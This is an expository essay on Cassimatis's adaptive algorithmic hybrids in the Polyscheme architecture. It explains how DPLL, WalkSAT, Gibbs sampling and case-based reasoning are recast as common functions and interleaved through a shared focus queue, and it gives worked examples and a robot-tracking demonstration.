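# Nick Cassimatis's adaptive algorithmic hybrids for combining search and inference in AI

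## The problem the architecture was meant to solve

An adaptive algorithmic hybrid is a computer program that interleaves the steps of two or more artificial-intelligence methods, so that each step of one method can use the others. It is adaptive because it chooses which method to run next based on what information it has and still lacks at that moment. Nick Cassimatis, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute (RPI), proposed such hybrids in the mid-2000s and developed them with a small group of colleagues. They built the hybrids in Polyscheme, a cognitive architecture that Cassimatis had designed as a doctoral student. A cognitive architecture is a fixed design for a whole intelligent system, including its memories, its modules and how control passes among them.

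In *An Architecture for Adaptive Algorithmic Hybrids*, Cassimatis, Bignoli and colleagues (2010) argued for hybrids on the grounds that most AI methods of the time achieved some of the qualities people want in an intelligent system by sacrificing others. Cassimatis makes the argument at more length in *Exploring the Effectiveness of Attention Manipulations on Operator Performance in C2 Task*, the final report of a project on "cyberoperations". The project produced a software agent that could interfere with someone's computer and tell whether the user had noticed. The agent needed a model of the user, but the available inference methods worked poorly for this task. Events stretched over time, there were many entities to track, it was often unclear whether two of them were the same, and the agent had to reason about a person's beliefs.

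### What each method gains and gives up

General search and probabilistic inference are flexible. A programmer can restate a wide variety of problems in a form they accept, and they still draw the correct conclusions when a fact or rule changes slightly. But they scale poorly, because a problem with n yes-or-no unknowns has 2ⁿ possible combinations of answers. Thirty unknowns already give more than a billion. Clever algorithms skip most of these combinations, but on large problems they can still need a prohibitive amount of time or memory.

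Reactive controllers tie a robot's actions closely to its latest sensor readings, so the robot can respond at once when something moves. But they generally cannot work out a complex plan or infer much about what the sensors do not detect.

A third family relies on large ready-made structures: frames (stored descriptions of typical objects or situations), scripts (stored sequences of events) and cases (records of particular problems and their solutions). A script for eating in a restaurant already contains ordering, eating and paying, so a program that uses it need not search for these steps. But the script puts payment at the end, so it fails in a café where customers pay first. Cassimatis argues that structures of all three kinds often fail in situations even slightly different from those they were created for.

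A small example helps explain most of the standard techniques that recur in the work on hybrids. Suppose a manager is drawing up a rota for Ann, Ben and Carl. Ann or Ben must work. If Ann works, Carl must work too. Carl works only when Ben does. Ann and Ben never work together.

This is a satisfiability (SAT) problem, which means finding truth values that make every clause of a logical formula true. Here the propositions are "Ann works", "Ben works" and "Carl works", and each of the manager's rules is a clause. Engineers can translate many practical problems into this form, including planning, fault diagnosis and circuit design.

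DPLL, named after Davis, Putnam, Logemann and Loveland, solves SAT problems by assuming a value for a variable, working out what follows, and backtracking on contradiction. If it assumes that Ann works, then Carl must work, so Ben must work, which breaks the last rule. DPLL then backtracks, assumes that Ann is off, and finds that Ben must work and that Carl can either work or be off. The algorithm is complete, meaning that with enough time it either finds a solution or proves that none exists.

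WalkSAT starts from random truth values and flips them one at a time. It usually picks the flip that leaves the most clauses true, but occasionally flips at random to avoid getting stuck. If it starts with all three people at work, sending Ann home solves the rota in one flip. However, WalkSAT is incomplete, because its failure to find a solution does not prove that none exists.

Gibbs sampling estimates the probability that a proposition is true. It gives every variable a starting value, then repeatedly redraws each one at random, with odds that depend on the current values of the others. After many rounds, the estimate is the fraction of rounds in which the proposition was true.

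Case-based reasoning solves a new problem by retrieving the solution to a similar old one and adapting it. For example, a manager could reuse last month's rota and change only the shifts that no longer fit. Adaptation is the hard part. Leake, Kinley and Wilson (1996) reported in *Acquiring Case Adaptation Knowledge* that giving such systems adequate knowledge of how to adapt cases had proved very difficult, and they turned to a mixture of rules and cases to do it.

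That difficulty suggests why a hybrid might be useful. A stored case can supply many truth values at once and bring WalkSAT close to a solution, and WalkSAT can then repair the values that do not fit the new problem. The trade-off argument depends on pairs like this one, in which each method makes up for a weakness of the other, because it is not obvious that combining methods generally combines their strengths, and a bad combination could be both slow and brittle.

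### Earlier ways of combining methods

Researchers had been combining AI methods for years before Polyscheme, and Cassimatis sorts most of their attempts into three kinds, each with its own defect.

Reductive approaches translate a problem from one method's language into another's and solve it with the second method. Cassimatis's example is first-order probabilistic logic, which states general rules that hold with some degree of confidence, such as "friends of smokers tend to smoke". A program can convert such rules into a network of connected variables and run belief propagation, a procedure in which neighbouring variables exchange messages about their likely values. Because belief propagation works on individual statements, the conversion has to replace each general rule with a separate copy for every combination of objects it could apply to, a step called grounding. Among 1,000 people,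 the relation "is a friend of" alone yields a million statements. However compact the original rules are, this approach has the limits of belief propagation, both in what it can represent and in how large a problem it can handle.

Modular approaches keep each method intact in its own module and let the modules send messages to one another. Cassimatis objected that these approaches normally allow a new algorithm to be added only as another module, and that one algorithm then can't draw on the inner workings of another. For instance, a route planner deciding which move to examine next can't use a probability estimate that another module is still computing. He accepted modules themselves, and Polyscheme has them too.

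Some methods combine algorithms only loosely. *Combining Multiple Heuristics Online* (Streeter, Golovin and Smith, 2007), presented at the same conference as Cassimatis's hybrids, showed how to learn a schedule for switching among several problem-solving heuristics, given only how long each one runs. The method interleaves whole runs of the heuristics as black boxes, so they don't have to exchange partial results and nobody has to rewrite them. SATzilla, another loose combination, chooses among existing SAT solvers for each problem. It was so successful in the 2007 SAT competition that publications on algorithm selection rose markedly afterwards. But switching and selecting work only when at least one of the available methods can solve the problem unaided, and Cassimatis wanted to solve problems that none of them could solve alone.

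Fixed hybrids closely integrate only a few algorithms, which their designers chose in advance. Two examples are ACT-R and CLARION, cognitive architectures that model human thinking. Both contain a production system, a store of if-then rules that fire when their conditions hold. When several rules could fire at once, both architectures choose among them using reinforcement learning, which favours choices that have led to reward before. A researcher who implements another algorithm in ACT-R or CLARION, such as a search procedure, gets no comparably close interaction between that algorithm and the rest of the system.

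This criticism concerns the range of fixed hybrids and leaves open whether they do their chosen job well. Others extended the approach by joining larger systems. In *SAL*, Jilk, Lebiere and colleagues (2008) combined ACT-R, itself a hybrid of symbolic and "subsymbolic" processes, with Leabra, an architecture built on neural networks. The result is broader than either part, but someone still had to engineer that particular combination. Cassimatis wanted a general way to combine algorithms. He proposed rebuilding them from a few shared operations so that a designer could mix their steps.

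### Whether integration is necessary

All of this assumes that different methods should be combined in one system. In *Integration without Integrated Models or Theories*, Hochstein questions a closely related assumption about science. He quotes Cassimatis's 2005 remark that the lack of integration among cognitive models is "a severe impediment" to a comprehensive model of human cognition. Hochstein replies that scientists can often understand a complicated thing through several models that contradict one another, and that merging them may be impossible. Each model simplifies in its own way, and the simplification often reveals some feature of the subject. Network models of the brain, for example, leave out the detailed structure of individual neurons to show how regions connect.

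He takes one illustration from the philosopher Michael Weisberg. The United States National Weather Service used three models of global air circulation, each with different idealising assumptions about the physics. Despite attempts to build a single model, the service concluded that it got the best predictions by using all three, although this was expensive.

The point is a good one against the demand for a single grand theory of the mind, but it has less force when applied to a machine that must act. A forecaster with three models that disagree still has to decide whether to issue a storm warning, and a robot that has lost sight of something has to turn left or right. The contradictory outputs must lead to one decision. In Hochstein's account, scientists reach it by relying on background commitments, often unspoken, about which inferences each model licenses. A robot has no scientist to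 do this, so its designers must build some equivalent into the program.

The objection also applies less to Polyscheme than the 2005 remark might suggest, because Polyscheme does not merge its modules' representations. A neural network in one module and a set of rules in another keep their own data structures and exchange only judgements about whether particular propositions are true. Hochstein's argument gives a reason to keep the representations separate, but it does not give a machine a way to choose between them when they disagree.

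### From the thesis to the 2010 article

The general theory of hybrids grew out of the modules. Cassimatis (2002) introduced the architecture in *Polyscheme*, his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The library record also names Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research whose work on frames in the 1970s produced one of the ready-made structures in the trade-off argument.

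Three principles guided the design of Polyscheme. First, different aspects of a situation call for different ways of representing knowledge and drawing inferences, so Cassimatis gave each aspect its own module, which he called a specialist. Second, specialists must communicate often, or one will reason from information that another could have corrected or completed. Polyscheme therefore has them all focus on the same thing at the same time. Third, some information matters more than the rest, and the order of attention affects the result, so the system needs a way to decide where to focus. In the thesis, each specialist could specify what it preferred to focus on through an "attraction" mechanism. Cassimatis had already found that he could produce search, script matching and several other kinds of inference by steering this common focus.

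Cassimatis tested the design by building S6, a system for common-sense physical reasoning. S6 received a two-dimensional view of a simple physical world, kept track of which object was which, inferred unseen events, predicted what would happen next, and revised its conclusions when new information arrived. It had specialised methods for identity, time, events, causality, space and paths, and it drew on scripts, frames, logical propositions, neural networks and constraint graphs. He gave it scenarios that psychologists use to find out what infants and young children know about physical objects, and it reasoned successfully about many of them.

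From this he concluded that Polyscheme mattered for systems "in any domain of human cognition". That is a large step from a simple simulated world, and it also assumes that the mechanisms people use for space, time and cause underlie most of their other thinking. Cassimatis later partly supported this hypothesis with a parser that used the mechanisms of a physical-reasoning model to analyse grammar, treating each sentence as an event and its words as smaller events within it. One parser makes the hypothesis more plausible but does not settle it, and in his project report Cassimatis left the question of how broadly such mappings apply to future research.

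Cassimatis first used the phrase "adaptive algorithmic hybrids" in a title a few years after his thesis, in the chapter "Adaptive Algorithmic Hybrids for Human-Level Artificial Intelligence." It appeared in *Advances in Artificial General Intelligence*, which Goertzel and Wang (2007) edited from contributions to a 2006 workshop. The publisher's summary of the chapter gives two hypotheses. The first is that most characteristics of human-level intelligence are each exhibited by some existing algorithm, but no single algorithm exhibits them all. The second is that a system with human-level intelligence "requires" adaptive hybrids of these algorithms. The second does not follow from the first, because someone might still invent a single algorithm that exhibits them all. The 2010 article is more careful, claiming only that hybrids are one way for designers to achieve robust intelligence.

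Two papers share the title *An Architecture for Adaptive Algorithmic Hybrids*. The earlier one is a seven-page conference paper from 2007 by Nicholas Cassimatis, Magdalena Bugajska, Scott Dugas, Arthi Murugesan and Paul Bello. The programme of AAAI (2007), the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, lists it for the poster session of 25 July, in a special track on Integrated Intelligence. The work listed alongside it included several robots that combined language, perception and spatial reasoning, so other groups were also treating integration as a research problem of its own.

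The later paper is a twelve-page article published in June 2010 in an IEEE journal on systems and cybernetics. By then, Perrin Bignoli and Unmesh Kurup had joined the original five, making a group of seven. They reported systems for planning, spatial reasoning, robotics and information retrieval, and claimed measurable gains as well as new abilities. The whole approach rests on the article's claim that methods as different as logical reasoning, probabilistic inference and case-based reasoning can all run on the same five basic operations, which the group called common functions.

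## How different algorithms become sequences of the same operations

Cassimatis uses "function" to mean purpose. The function of a sorting algorithm, for example, is to put a collection in order. Two programs can serve the same purpose in quite different ways.

### The notation and the five functions

The common functions operate on propositions of the form P(x, t, w), which means that relation P holds for object x (or for several objects) during time interval t in world w. A world is a complete history of states. R is the real world, and any other world is an imagined alternative. In the manager's rota, Works(Ann, Monday, R) means that Ann works on Monday in the real world, while Works(Ann, Monday, w1) means that she does so in the imagined world w1. P/w is shorthand for proposition P considered in world w. Cassimatis uses E, for "eternity", for the interval that contains all others, so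 Same(x, y, E, w) means that x and y are permanently the same object in w.

A proposition can be true (T), false (F) or unknown (U). The five common functions work on these values, and the rota supplies a simple example of each:

| Common function | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Store(P, TV) | Records truth value TV for proposition P | Record that Ann works |
| OpinionOn(P) | Returns a truth value for P | Return "unknown" for "Carl works" |
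| ForwardInference(BK) | Takes a set of propositions with truth values, BK, and returns what follows | From "Ann works", return "Carl works" |
| RequestInformation(P) | Returns propositions whose truth would help to settle P | For "Carl works", return "Ben works" |
| Matches(O, BK, W) | Returns the objects that O might be identical to in world W | For "whoever opened the shop", return Ann and Ben |

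Because every proposition includes a world, a program can store, look up and infer things about an imagined situation just as it does about the real one. Cassimatis therefore treats the ability to represent alternate worlds as part of all five functions rather than as a sixth.

When an algorithm performs a common function on a proposition, it attends to that proposition. Each such event is called an attention fixation, and the sequence of fixations an algorithm makes as it runs is called its focus trace.

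### Three algorithms rewritten

DPLL, the complete SAT algorithm that assumes values and backtracks, starts from a proposition and a truth value to try for it. In Cassimatis's version it then takes these steps:

1. Create a new world in which the proposition has that value.
2. Call ForwardInference. If it returns a contradiction, report failure.
3. If every clause is true in this world, report success.
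4. Otherwise call RequestInformation to get another proposition.
5. Repeat the procedure with that proposition true and, if this fails, with it false.

ForwardInference here is mostly unit propagation, which *Driving CDCL Search* (2016) describes as the main inference rule of a SAT solver. Under this rule, when all but one part of a clause are false, the remaining part must be true.

An invented formula, not one of Cassimatis's, shows the steps at work. It has three clauses: (a or b), (not a or c) and (not b or c). Let C be the statement that all three hold. If DPLL begins by assuming a, the second clause forces c to be true, and the search is over:

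```
Store(a/w1, T)            assume a in world w1
ForwardInference(a/w1)    returns c = T
Store(c/w1, T)
OpinionOn(C/w1)           returns T
```

The value of b makes no difference. Cassimatis's listing describes the assumption and the final check in ordinary words, but Store and OpinionOn are the natural calls for them.

WalkSAT, which flips one value at a time, starts by storing a random truth value for every proposition. It then calls OpinionOn(C). If the result is true, it returns the current values. If not, it flips a random proposition with a fixed probability p. Otherwise, it passes all the propositions and their values to ForwardInference, which returns the proposition whose flip would make the most clauses true. WalkSAT stores the new value and checks C again, up to a set number of flips.

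Suppose the random start makes a, b and c all false. Only (a or b) fails, and any single flip would still leave two of the three clauses true, so ForwardInference has to break a tie. If it picks a, the run is:

```
Store(a, F)
Store(b, F)
Store(c, F)
OpinionOn(C)              returns F
ForwardInference(BK)      returns a = T
Store(a, T)
OpinionOn(C)              returns F
ForwardInference(BK)      returns c = T
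Store(c, T)
OpinionOn(C)              returns T
```

Cassimatis's version of WalkSAT differs slightly from the standard one because it looks for the best flip anywhere in the formula, which is the rule of an older algorithm, GSAT. The standard version, as *Learning Interpretable Heuristics for WalkSAT* (2023) describes it, picks a false clause at random and then flips a variable in that clause. It chooses the variable either at random or by a score, such as how few true clauses the flip would make false. Fukunaga lists GSAT (1992) and WalkSAT (1994) as separate heuristics, and Cassimatis cites the 1992 paper for WalkSAT. Cassimatis's listing also has a misprint in the random flip, where R, the symbol for the real world, appears instead of P.

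The difference affects how well the algorithm searches. Gent and Walsh, in *Unsatisfied Variables in Local Search*, give two reasons for concentrating on false clauses. Any solution must reverse at least one variable in each false clause. Flipping such a variable also always changes which clauses are false, which moves the search somewhere new. In the example, the standard algorithm must begin with a or b, while Cassimatis's version could equally well begin with c. But the standard algorithm also fits his scheme, since RequestInformation(C) could return the variables of a randomly chosen false clause.

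Gibbs sampling estimates the probability of a proposition by generating many worlds and finding the share in which it is true. The program starts with some assignment of values in world w0. In each round, it goes through the propositions in order. For each one, it looks up the latest values of the others with OpinionOn and passes them to ForwardInference. Here ForwardInference draws a value at random, with odds that depend on the proposition's Markov blanket, the variables that make all the rest irrelevant once their values are known. The program stores the result in that round's world. The world numbers in Cassimatis's listing are muddled, but the standard procedure uses the new values for propositions already redrawn in the current round and the previous round's values for the others.

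Take another invented case. It rains on 20% of days. The grass is wet on 90% of rainy days and on 10% of dry ones, and today it is wet. Rain with wet grass has probability 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and wet grass without rain has probability 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The chance that it rained is therefore 0.18/0.26, or about 0.69, and ForwardInference draws "rain" with those odds:

```
OpinionOn(wet/w0)                 returns T
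ForwardInference({(wet, T)})      draws rain = T
Store(rain/w1, T)
OpinionOn(wet/w1)                 returns T
ForwardInference({(wet, T)})      draws rain = F
Store(rain/w2, F)
```

The trace continues for as many rounds as the programmer wants. After 1,000 rounds, the share of worlds with rain will usually be within three percentage points of 69%. Each draw is independent of the last because there is only one unknown. In a larger problem, the unknowns influence one another, and the program may need many rounds before the shares settle.

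### Two ways to make a hybrid

Once two algorithms have focus traces, a programmer can interleave the traces. Cassimatis defines an algorithm H as a hybrid of A1 and A2 if H's focus trace includes fixations from both. In his example, which combines search with case-based reasoning, a remembered case fails at one point on the way to a goal, and fixations from the search get the program past that point.

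Cassimatis adds cases to WalkSAT by letting ForwardInference return propositions that were true in sufficiently similar past situations. In the three-clause example, suppose the program remembers solving a similar formula that lacked the clause (not a or c), with a true and b and c false. The program stores this old solution, finds that C is still false, and returns to ordinary WalkSAT, which flips c.

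The definition requires less than the close integration it is meant to capture. A program that ran all of WalkSAT and then all of DPLL would have a trace with fixations from both, yet it would be no more integrated than the schedules of Streeter and colleagues, which treat solvers as black boxes and switch between them. In a close hybrid, the fixations of one algorithm must also change what the other does next. This happens in the example because WalkSAT continues from the values that the case supplied.

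The second way to make a hybrid leaves the focus trace alone and changes how the program carries out each function. Cassimatis and colleagues give this idea, the multiple implementation principle, as one of the two beliefs behind their architecture. Very different methods can perform the same function:

- A rule-based system stores information by keeping a list of the propositions it has received or inferred. A neural network can store a pattern in the strengths of its connections.
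- Rules perform forward inference when their conditions match known facts and they add a conclusion. A neural network does it by turning input values into output values. If one input unit represents a temperature of 25 degrees, its activity can stand for the proposition Temperature(25).
- A theorem prover requests information by setting itself a subgoal. A robot can do so by pointing its camera at the object in question.
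- An object-recognition program finds matches by comparing what it sees with stored objects. A case-based system does something similar when it retrieves an old problem.

A neural network could supply each step of Gibbs sampling. For the wet grass, the network would take "wet" as its input and return 0.69 as the chance of rain, and the program would draw a value with those odds. The network would do all the calculation, but the order in which the program attended to propositions would make the process Gibbs sampling. Cassimatis offers this as a hypothetical example. The result would depend on the network, so if it returned 0.8 instead of 0.69, the sampler's estimate would converge to 0.8.

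Several methods can also carry out the same function at once. If one of them processes new sensor readings, every step of an algorithm that uses the function can take those readings into account. *An architectural framework for complex cognition*, a later paper on Polyscheme, contrasts this with giving each step to whichever representation suits it best. It argues that maintaining several representations at every step makes integration harder but the agent more flexible.

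### How an algorithm chooses its next operation

A system that can run many algorithms needs some way to choose among them. Cassimatis proposes that the algorithms already provide one, because each selects its next operation in response to a problem in its own knowledge. He calls this the cognitive self-regulation principle and also wrote a chapter on it for *Integrated Models of Cognitive Systems*, edited by Gray.

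In DPLL, the problem is ignorance about whether a proposition is true, and the program responds by exploring a world in which it is. In planning, the problem is often a conflict between possible next actions. Like DPLL, Gibbs sampling starts from an unknown value, but it uses probabilities to visit likely worlds more often than unlikely ones. Case-based reasoning handles ignorance by searching for a similar problem that has already been solved.

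Cassimatis compares the principle to Soar, a cognitive architecture that works by choosing operators, which are possible changes to the current state. When Soar cannot choose, it reaches an impasse. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) lists four types: a tie, a conflict, a rejection and a missing choice. Each creates a substate, in which Soar runs a separate decision process to resolve the impasse. A substate can reach its own impasse, and *NL2GenSym* (2025) notes that in theory this nesting can continue indefinitely.

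The parallel with DPLL is close. If Soar were drawing up the rota and had no preference between Ann and Ben, it would open a substate to break the tie. DPLL would open a world in which Ann works and derive what followed. The main difference is that an impasse in Soar concerns which operator to apply, while Cassimatis's examples mostly concern whether a proposition is true. Soar can also learn by compiling the resolution of an impasse into a new rule, which is called chunking, whereas the self-regulation principle covers only the choice of the next operation.

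The principle fits some of Cassimatis's own examples better than others. WalkSAT responds to conflict, since it keeps flipping values while any clause is false. But in his version of Gibbs sampling, ignorance determines only which variables the program redraws, not their order, which is fixed.

### A real unity or a common interface

Of the five common functions, ForwardInference is the only one that all three listings call by name, and none of them uses Matches. ForwardInference does something different in each. In DPLL it deduces that c must be true given a. In WalkSAT it chooses a flip, which is a guess that a later step may reverse. In Gibbs sampling it makes a random draw, so the same input can give "true" one time and "false" the next. Cassimatis describes the function as "infer what follows", which really fits only its use in DPLL.

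The three uses share the form of their input and output, and that form is loose enough to fit almost any algorithm. A programmer could put an entire SAT solver inside ForwardInference and describe its whole run as one call. Being able to rewrite algorithms in common functions is therefore weak evidence that they are deeply similar. How finely the rewriting divides an algorithm matters more, because another method can't intervene in the middle of a call. WalkSAT, for instance, compares all the possible flips inside a single call.

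Cassimatis's best reply is that a common interface is enough. WalkSAT can use a value that came from a case as long as both methods read and write truth values for the same propositions. They can arrive at those values differently, as the multiple implementation principle assumes they will. This is a good defence of the engineering, but it makes the claim more modest. The common functions let logical reasoning, sampling and memory exchange results at every step, but this does not show that the three are fundamentally the same process.

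Work on SAT independently supports such exchanges. Gent and Walsh tried local search, the family to which WalkSAT belongs, on the zebra problem, a logic puzzle with 205 variables and a single solution. GSAT with random flips in false clauses solved it in 23 of 100 tries, averaging 56,300 flips. The Davis-Putnam procedure, a backtracking method like DPLL, needed 114 branches, helped by 1,663 unit propagations. Gent and Walsh concluded that such problems would probably stay hard for local search unless someone could combine it with this kind of propagation.

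The 2001 algorithm UnitWalk comes very close to interleaving the traces of DPLL and WalkSAT. *Towards Ultra Rapid Restarts* (2014) describes how it starts with a random value for every variable and goes through the variables in random order. It fixes each one at its current value, works out what follows by unit propagation, and copies the consequences into the full assignment. UnitWalk's designers did this without a general theory of common functions. To be useful, the theory would have to make many such combinations easier to build.

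### What interleaving can break

A hybrid does not automatically inherit the guarantees of the original algorithms. DPLL is complete only if the values it treats as known really are known. Suppose a hybrid starts WalkSAT on the three-clause formula with every value false. These values are guesses, but DPLL then reads the stored value c = F as a fact. Since c is false, unit propagation makes a false by the second clause and b false by the third. The first clause then fails, and DPLL reports that the formula has no solution, although it has three.

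Cassimatis's notation allows a designer to repair this by keeping WalkSAT's guesses in a separate world. A designer can also restrict what the guesses influence. If WalkSAT only suggests which proposition DPLL should try next, or which value to try first, a poor suggestion wastes time but cannot rule out a solution. *Recent Trends in Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a 2023 review, describes a hybrid of this kind built by Cai and colleagues. Its main solver is a modern descendant of DPLL that learns a new clause from each contradiction, and local search helps it decide where to branch. The main solver and local search exchange information often, and the hybrid considerably outperformed the main solvers alone on SAT competition problems from 2019 to 2022.

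Completeness is harder to guarantee when local search controls the hybrid. In 1997 Selman and colleagues challenged researchers to design a competitive local search solver that was also complete, and *Towards Ultra Rapid Restarts* reported hardly any progress by 2014. Some hybrids use a complete solver as well. In HBISAT, which *On the Effect of Learned Clauses on Stochastic Local Search* (2020) describes, local search sends its false clauses to a complete solver, which either satisfies them or finds a subset that cannot be satisfied. Cassimatis says that inference in a database retrieval system built in Polyscheme is sound and complete if the system's modules meet certain requirements, which he considers easy to check in practice.

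Sampling is easier to get wrong, because even the order of the steps can bias the result. Suppose a hybrid prioritizes conflicts, as the self-regulation principle suggests. "No rain" fits poorly with wet grass, so the program redraws rain whenever its current value is false and keeps it when it is true. Once rain is drawn as true, it stays true, so the share of worlds with rain approaches 100% instead of 69%, even though every draw used the correct odds.

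Letting a sampler choose which variable to update can save a lot of time, because some variables need many more updates than others. But it can also stop the sampler from converging, even when the choice is almost uniform, as Latuszyński, Roberts and Rosenthal (2011) showed in *Adaptive Gibbs samplers and related MCMC methods*. In their example, the sampler picks each of two variables with a probability close to one half, with a slight bias that depends on the current values and shrinks towards zero as the run goes on. The sampler would converge correctly if the probabilities were fixed and equal, but with this bias there is a positive chance that the values drift off to infinity.

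Latuszyński and colleagues also proved that convergence is guaranteed under three conditions. The selection probabilities must change by less and less over time, every variable must keep at least some minimum chance of selection, and a sampler with suitable fixed probabilities must converge at a uniform rate from any starting point. The last condition is often easy to meet for problems with finitely many states. The first two are harder for an adaptive hybrid to meet because its focus may shift at any moment to whichever proposition seems most urgent.

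## How Polyscheme runs a hybrid

In Polyscheme, a component called the focus manager supplies one proposition at a time, and all the modules, called specialists, must process it before the system moves on. Cassimatis experimented with several kinds of focus manager but explains the architecture with a simple one, a queue of propositions waiting for attention. Specialists can add propositions to the queue, delete them or change their order, so no single algorithm decides which proposition the system attends to next.

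### The control loop

Every specialist must provide four procedures. Three are the common functions OpinionOn, Store and Matches, and the fourth, ModifyFM, changes the queue. Polyscheme repeats the same loop for as long as it runs:

```
repeat forever:
    take the next proposition, P, from the focus manager
    call OpinionOn(P) in every specialist
    pass all the opinions to every specialist through Store
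    let every specialist change the queue through ModifyFM
```

An opinion is a truth value. The loop collects all the opinions before passing any on, so that no specialist draws a conclusion from a value that another has determined to be wrong. Sharing one focus also helps because a proposition that one specialist put on the queue may matter to another that would not have requested it.

The loop has no step for settling disagreements between specialists. If one returns "true" and another "false", every specialist receives both values, and each specialist's designer must decide how it handles them.

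Specialists don't need separate procedures for two of the five common functions, ForwardInference and RequestInformation, because other required procedures perform them. A specialist performs forward inference inside Store, where it infers what follows from a truth value it receives and keeps the result. It requests information through ModifyFM, by queuing propositions that would help to settle a question. It also shares its conclusions through ModifyFM. Because it can't send them directly to other specialists, it queues the proposition it has inferred and gives its opinion when that proposition comes into focus.

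### A two-step inference in four fixations

Cassimatis illustrates the loop with three specialists. A perception specialist can see that A and C are true. A rule specialist contains the rule that A implies B. A neural-network specialist classifies any situation in which B and C are true as D. For instance, A could be "the kettle is steaming", B "the water is hot", C "there is a teabag in the cup" and D "someone is making tea". The perception specialist begins by queuing A and C:

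| Focus | Opinion | What happens next | Queue afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Perception: true | The rule specialist infers B and queues it | B, C |
| B | Rules: true | The neural network stores B | C |
| C | Perception: true | The neural network infers D and queues it | D |
| D | Neural network: true | All the specialists learn D | Empty |

This takes four fixations for only two inferences because a specialist learns what another has seen or inferred only when that proposition is in focus. The rule specialist infers B during the first fixation, but the neural network does not learn B until the second. The order of B and C doesn't change the total. If the rule specialist had put B at the back of the queue, the network would have learned C first and inferred D when B came into focus.

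Cassimatis admits that the process is cumbersome, but it lets every specialist contradict an intermediate conclusion before another specialist builds on it. If the perception specialist also had a thermometer in the kettle and the water was cold, it would return "false" for B in the second fixation, before the network had classified anything. But the specialists can check only the proposition in focus, so a specialist that draws several conclusions in a row inside one call to Store, as DPLL does in unit propagation, can still build on a value that another specialist would have rejected.

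### Algorithms as policies for the queue

In this design, an algorithm is largely a policy for choosing the next focus, and a designer writes that policy in ModifyFM. Cassimatis gives four examples:

| Specialist | Condition | Change to the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint specialist for WalkSAT | Some clause is false | Put the proposition involved in the most conflicting clauses at the front |
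| Constraint specialist for DPLL | The formula is not yet satisfied | Choose an unknown proposition at random and put it and its negation at the front |
| Case specialist | The proposition in focus is unknown and belongs to a structure very similar to a remembered one | Rewrite the old case with the current objects and times, and add the resulting propositions |
| Perception specialist | The sensors show that a proposition has changed its truth value | Put that proposition at the front |

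The DPLL policy produces backtracking because the newest choice always goes to the front of the queue. In the manager's rota, the specialist might queue "Ann works" followed by "Ann does not work". When "Ann works" comes into focus, Store performs unit propagation and reaches a contradiction, as before. The system then tries the alternative by moving to the next item in the queue, "Ann does not work". The policy chooses propositions at random, but Cassimatis notes that a designer could put a better selection rule into ModifyFM.

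In the WalkSAT policy, ModifyFM chooses the flip. It counts the conflicts that a flip could repair but ignores any new ones it would cause, whereas ForwardInference, in his abstract version of the algorithm, chose the flip that would make the most clauses true. With a, b and c all false in the earlier three-clause formula, ModifyFM must choose a or b, like standard WalkSAT. The description also leaves two gaps that a programmer would have to fill. It omits the random flips, and no procedure supplies the flipped value, since the constraint specialist's OpinionOn returns "unknown" for everything except the proposition that the whole formula is satisfied.

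Cassimatis leaves open how the case specialist should store cases and measure similarity, because he wanted to provide a framework for integration rather than recommend particular methods. The specialist adapts an old case only by substituting the current objects and times. It leaves anything else that no longer fits for another algorithm to repair.

### One hybrid, step by step

WalkSAT can do these repairs. A designer combines it with case-based reasoning by putting a constraint specialist and a case specialist in the same system. Suppose the manager's rota now has twenty shifts. WalkSAT runs as usual until the shifts in focus resemble part of last month's rota. The case specialist then queues the rest of that rota.

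Cassimatis describes this as essentially flipping several truth values at once. The system still attends to the shifts one by one, but it no longer has to search for their values. Suppose Carl has changed his hours, so two of the twenty old values no longer fit. Some clauses about Carl are now false, so the constraint specialist moves those two shifts to the front of the queue, and WalkSAT continues from a nearly correct rota.

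Now Ben reports that he can't work on Friday. A perception specialist that monitors messages puts this fact at the front of the queue. When the fact comes into focus, the constraint specialist stores it as a new clause, which the current rota may violate. The case specialist also records the fact and can use it in its next search for a similar case. The search for a rota continues with the new information instead of restarting.

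Cassimatis's design is meant to let such news in almost immediately, but his simple queue doesn't guarantee this. The specialists modify the queue in turn, so if two of them put something at the front, the later one's item goes first. A constraint specialist that always had its turn after the perception specialist could keep putting its own items ahead of the news. The designer can prevent this by giving the perception specialist the last turn.

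This hybrid is adaptive in a limited sense. At every step, the specialists check for unknown values, conflicts, similar cases and changed sensor readings. The results determine the next focus, without any component signaling a switch from WalkSAT to case-based reasoning. But the checks stay the same, and the system does not learn to combine its methods better. If the case specialist keeps retrieving unhelpful cases, for example, it does not raise its threshold for similarity.

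### The robot that changed its mind

Cassimatis's main demonstration of these ideas was a mobile robot that had to follow another robot, even when objects hid it from view. The task builds on a puzzle that Cassimatis, Trafton and colleagues described at the US Naval Research Laboratory in *A Task Domain for Combining and Evaluating Robotics and Cognitive Modeling Techniques*. A robot rolls behind a screen, and one that looks the same rolls out on the other side. The two could be the same robot if someone put a barrier behind the screen only afterwards, but they must be different if the barrier was already there, because the first robot could not pass through it and did not have time to go around.

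In the demonstration, the target disappeared behind an obstacle, and an identical-looking robot emerged on the left. The tracking robot inferred that this was the target and drove towards it. From its new position, it saw another obstacle that would have blocked the target's path, so it concluded that the two robots were different.

The perception specialist detected the types and locations of objects. A path specialist stored scripts of routes that robots typically take, and a physical-constraint specialist kept track of rules, such as that objects do not pass through each other. *Report #4*, by a student named He, summarizes a 2004 paper on the robot and also lists specialists for tracking, causal rules, identity hypotheses, and differences. In He's account, the difference specialist detected that the second obstacle contradicted the earlier assumption of a clear path, which started a backtracking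 search that revised the conclusion.

The scripts served much the same purpose as cases in the rota. They let the robot find a continuous path between two sightings faster than by search alone. If a script did not quite fit, the constraint specialist detected the contradiction, and the system searched for changes to the script. The queue also had a feature called a satisfaction condition for discarding questions that no longer mattered. If a proposition was on the queue only to help settle another one, the focus manager removed it once the other was settled.

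Cassimatis says that conventional methods could not handle this task. Purely reactive systems could not reason about hidden objects, and traditional planners could not cope with the incomplete information and the side effects of the robots' actions. A SAT encoding of the physical constraints exhausted the memory of typical desktop computers at grid sizes of around 5×5×5. Such a grid has only 125 cells, but grounding a rule that mentions any three locations would produce 125³, or nearly two million, copies for each object and moment. Cassimatis does not describe his encoding, so it is hard to tell whether a more compact one would have worked.

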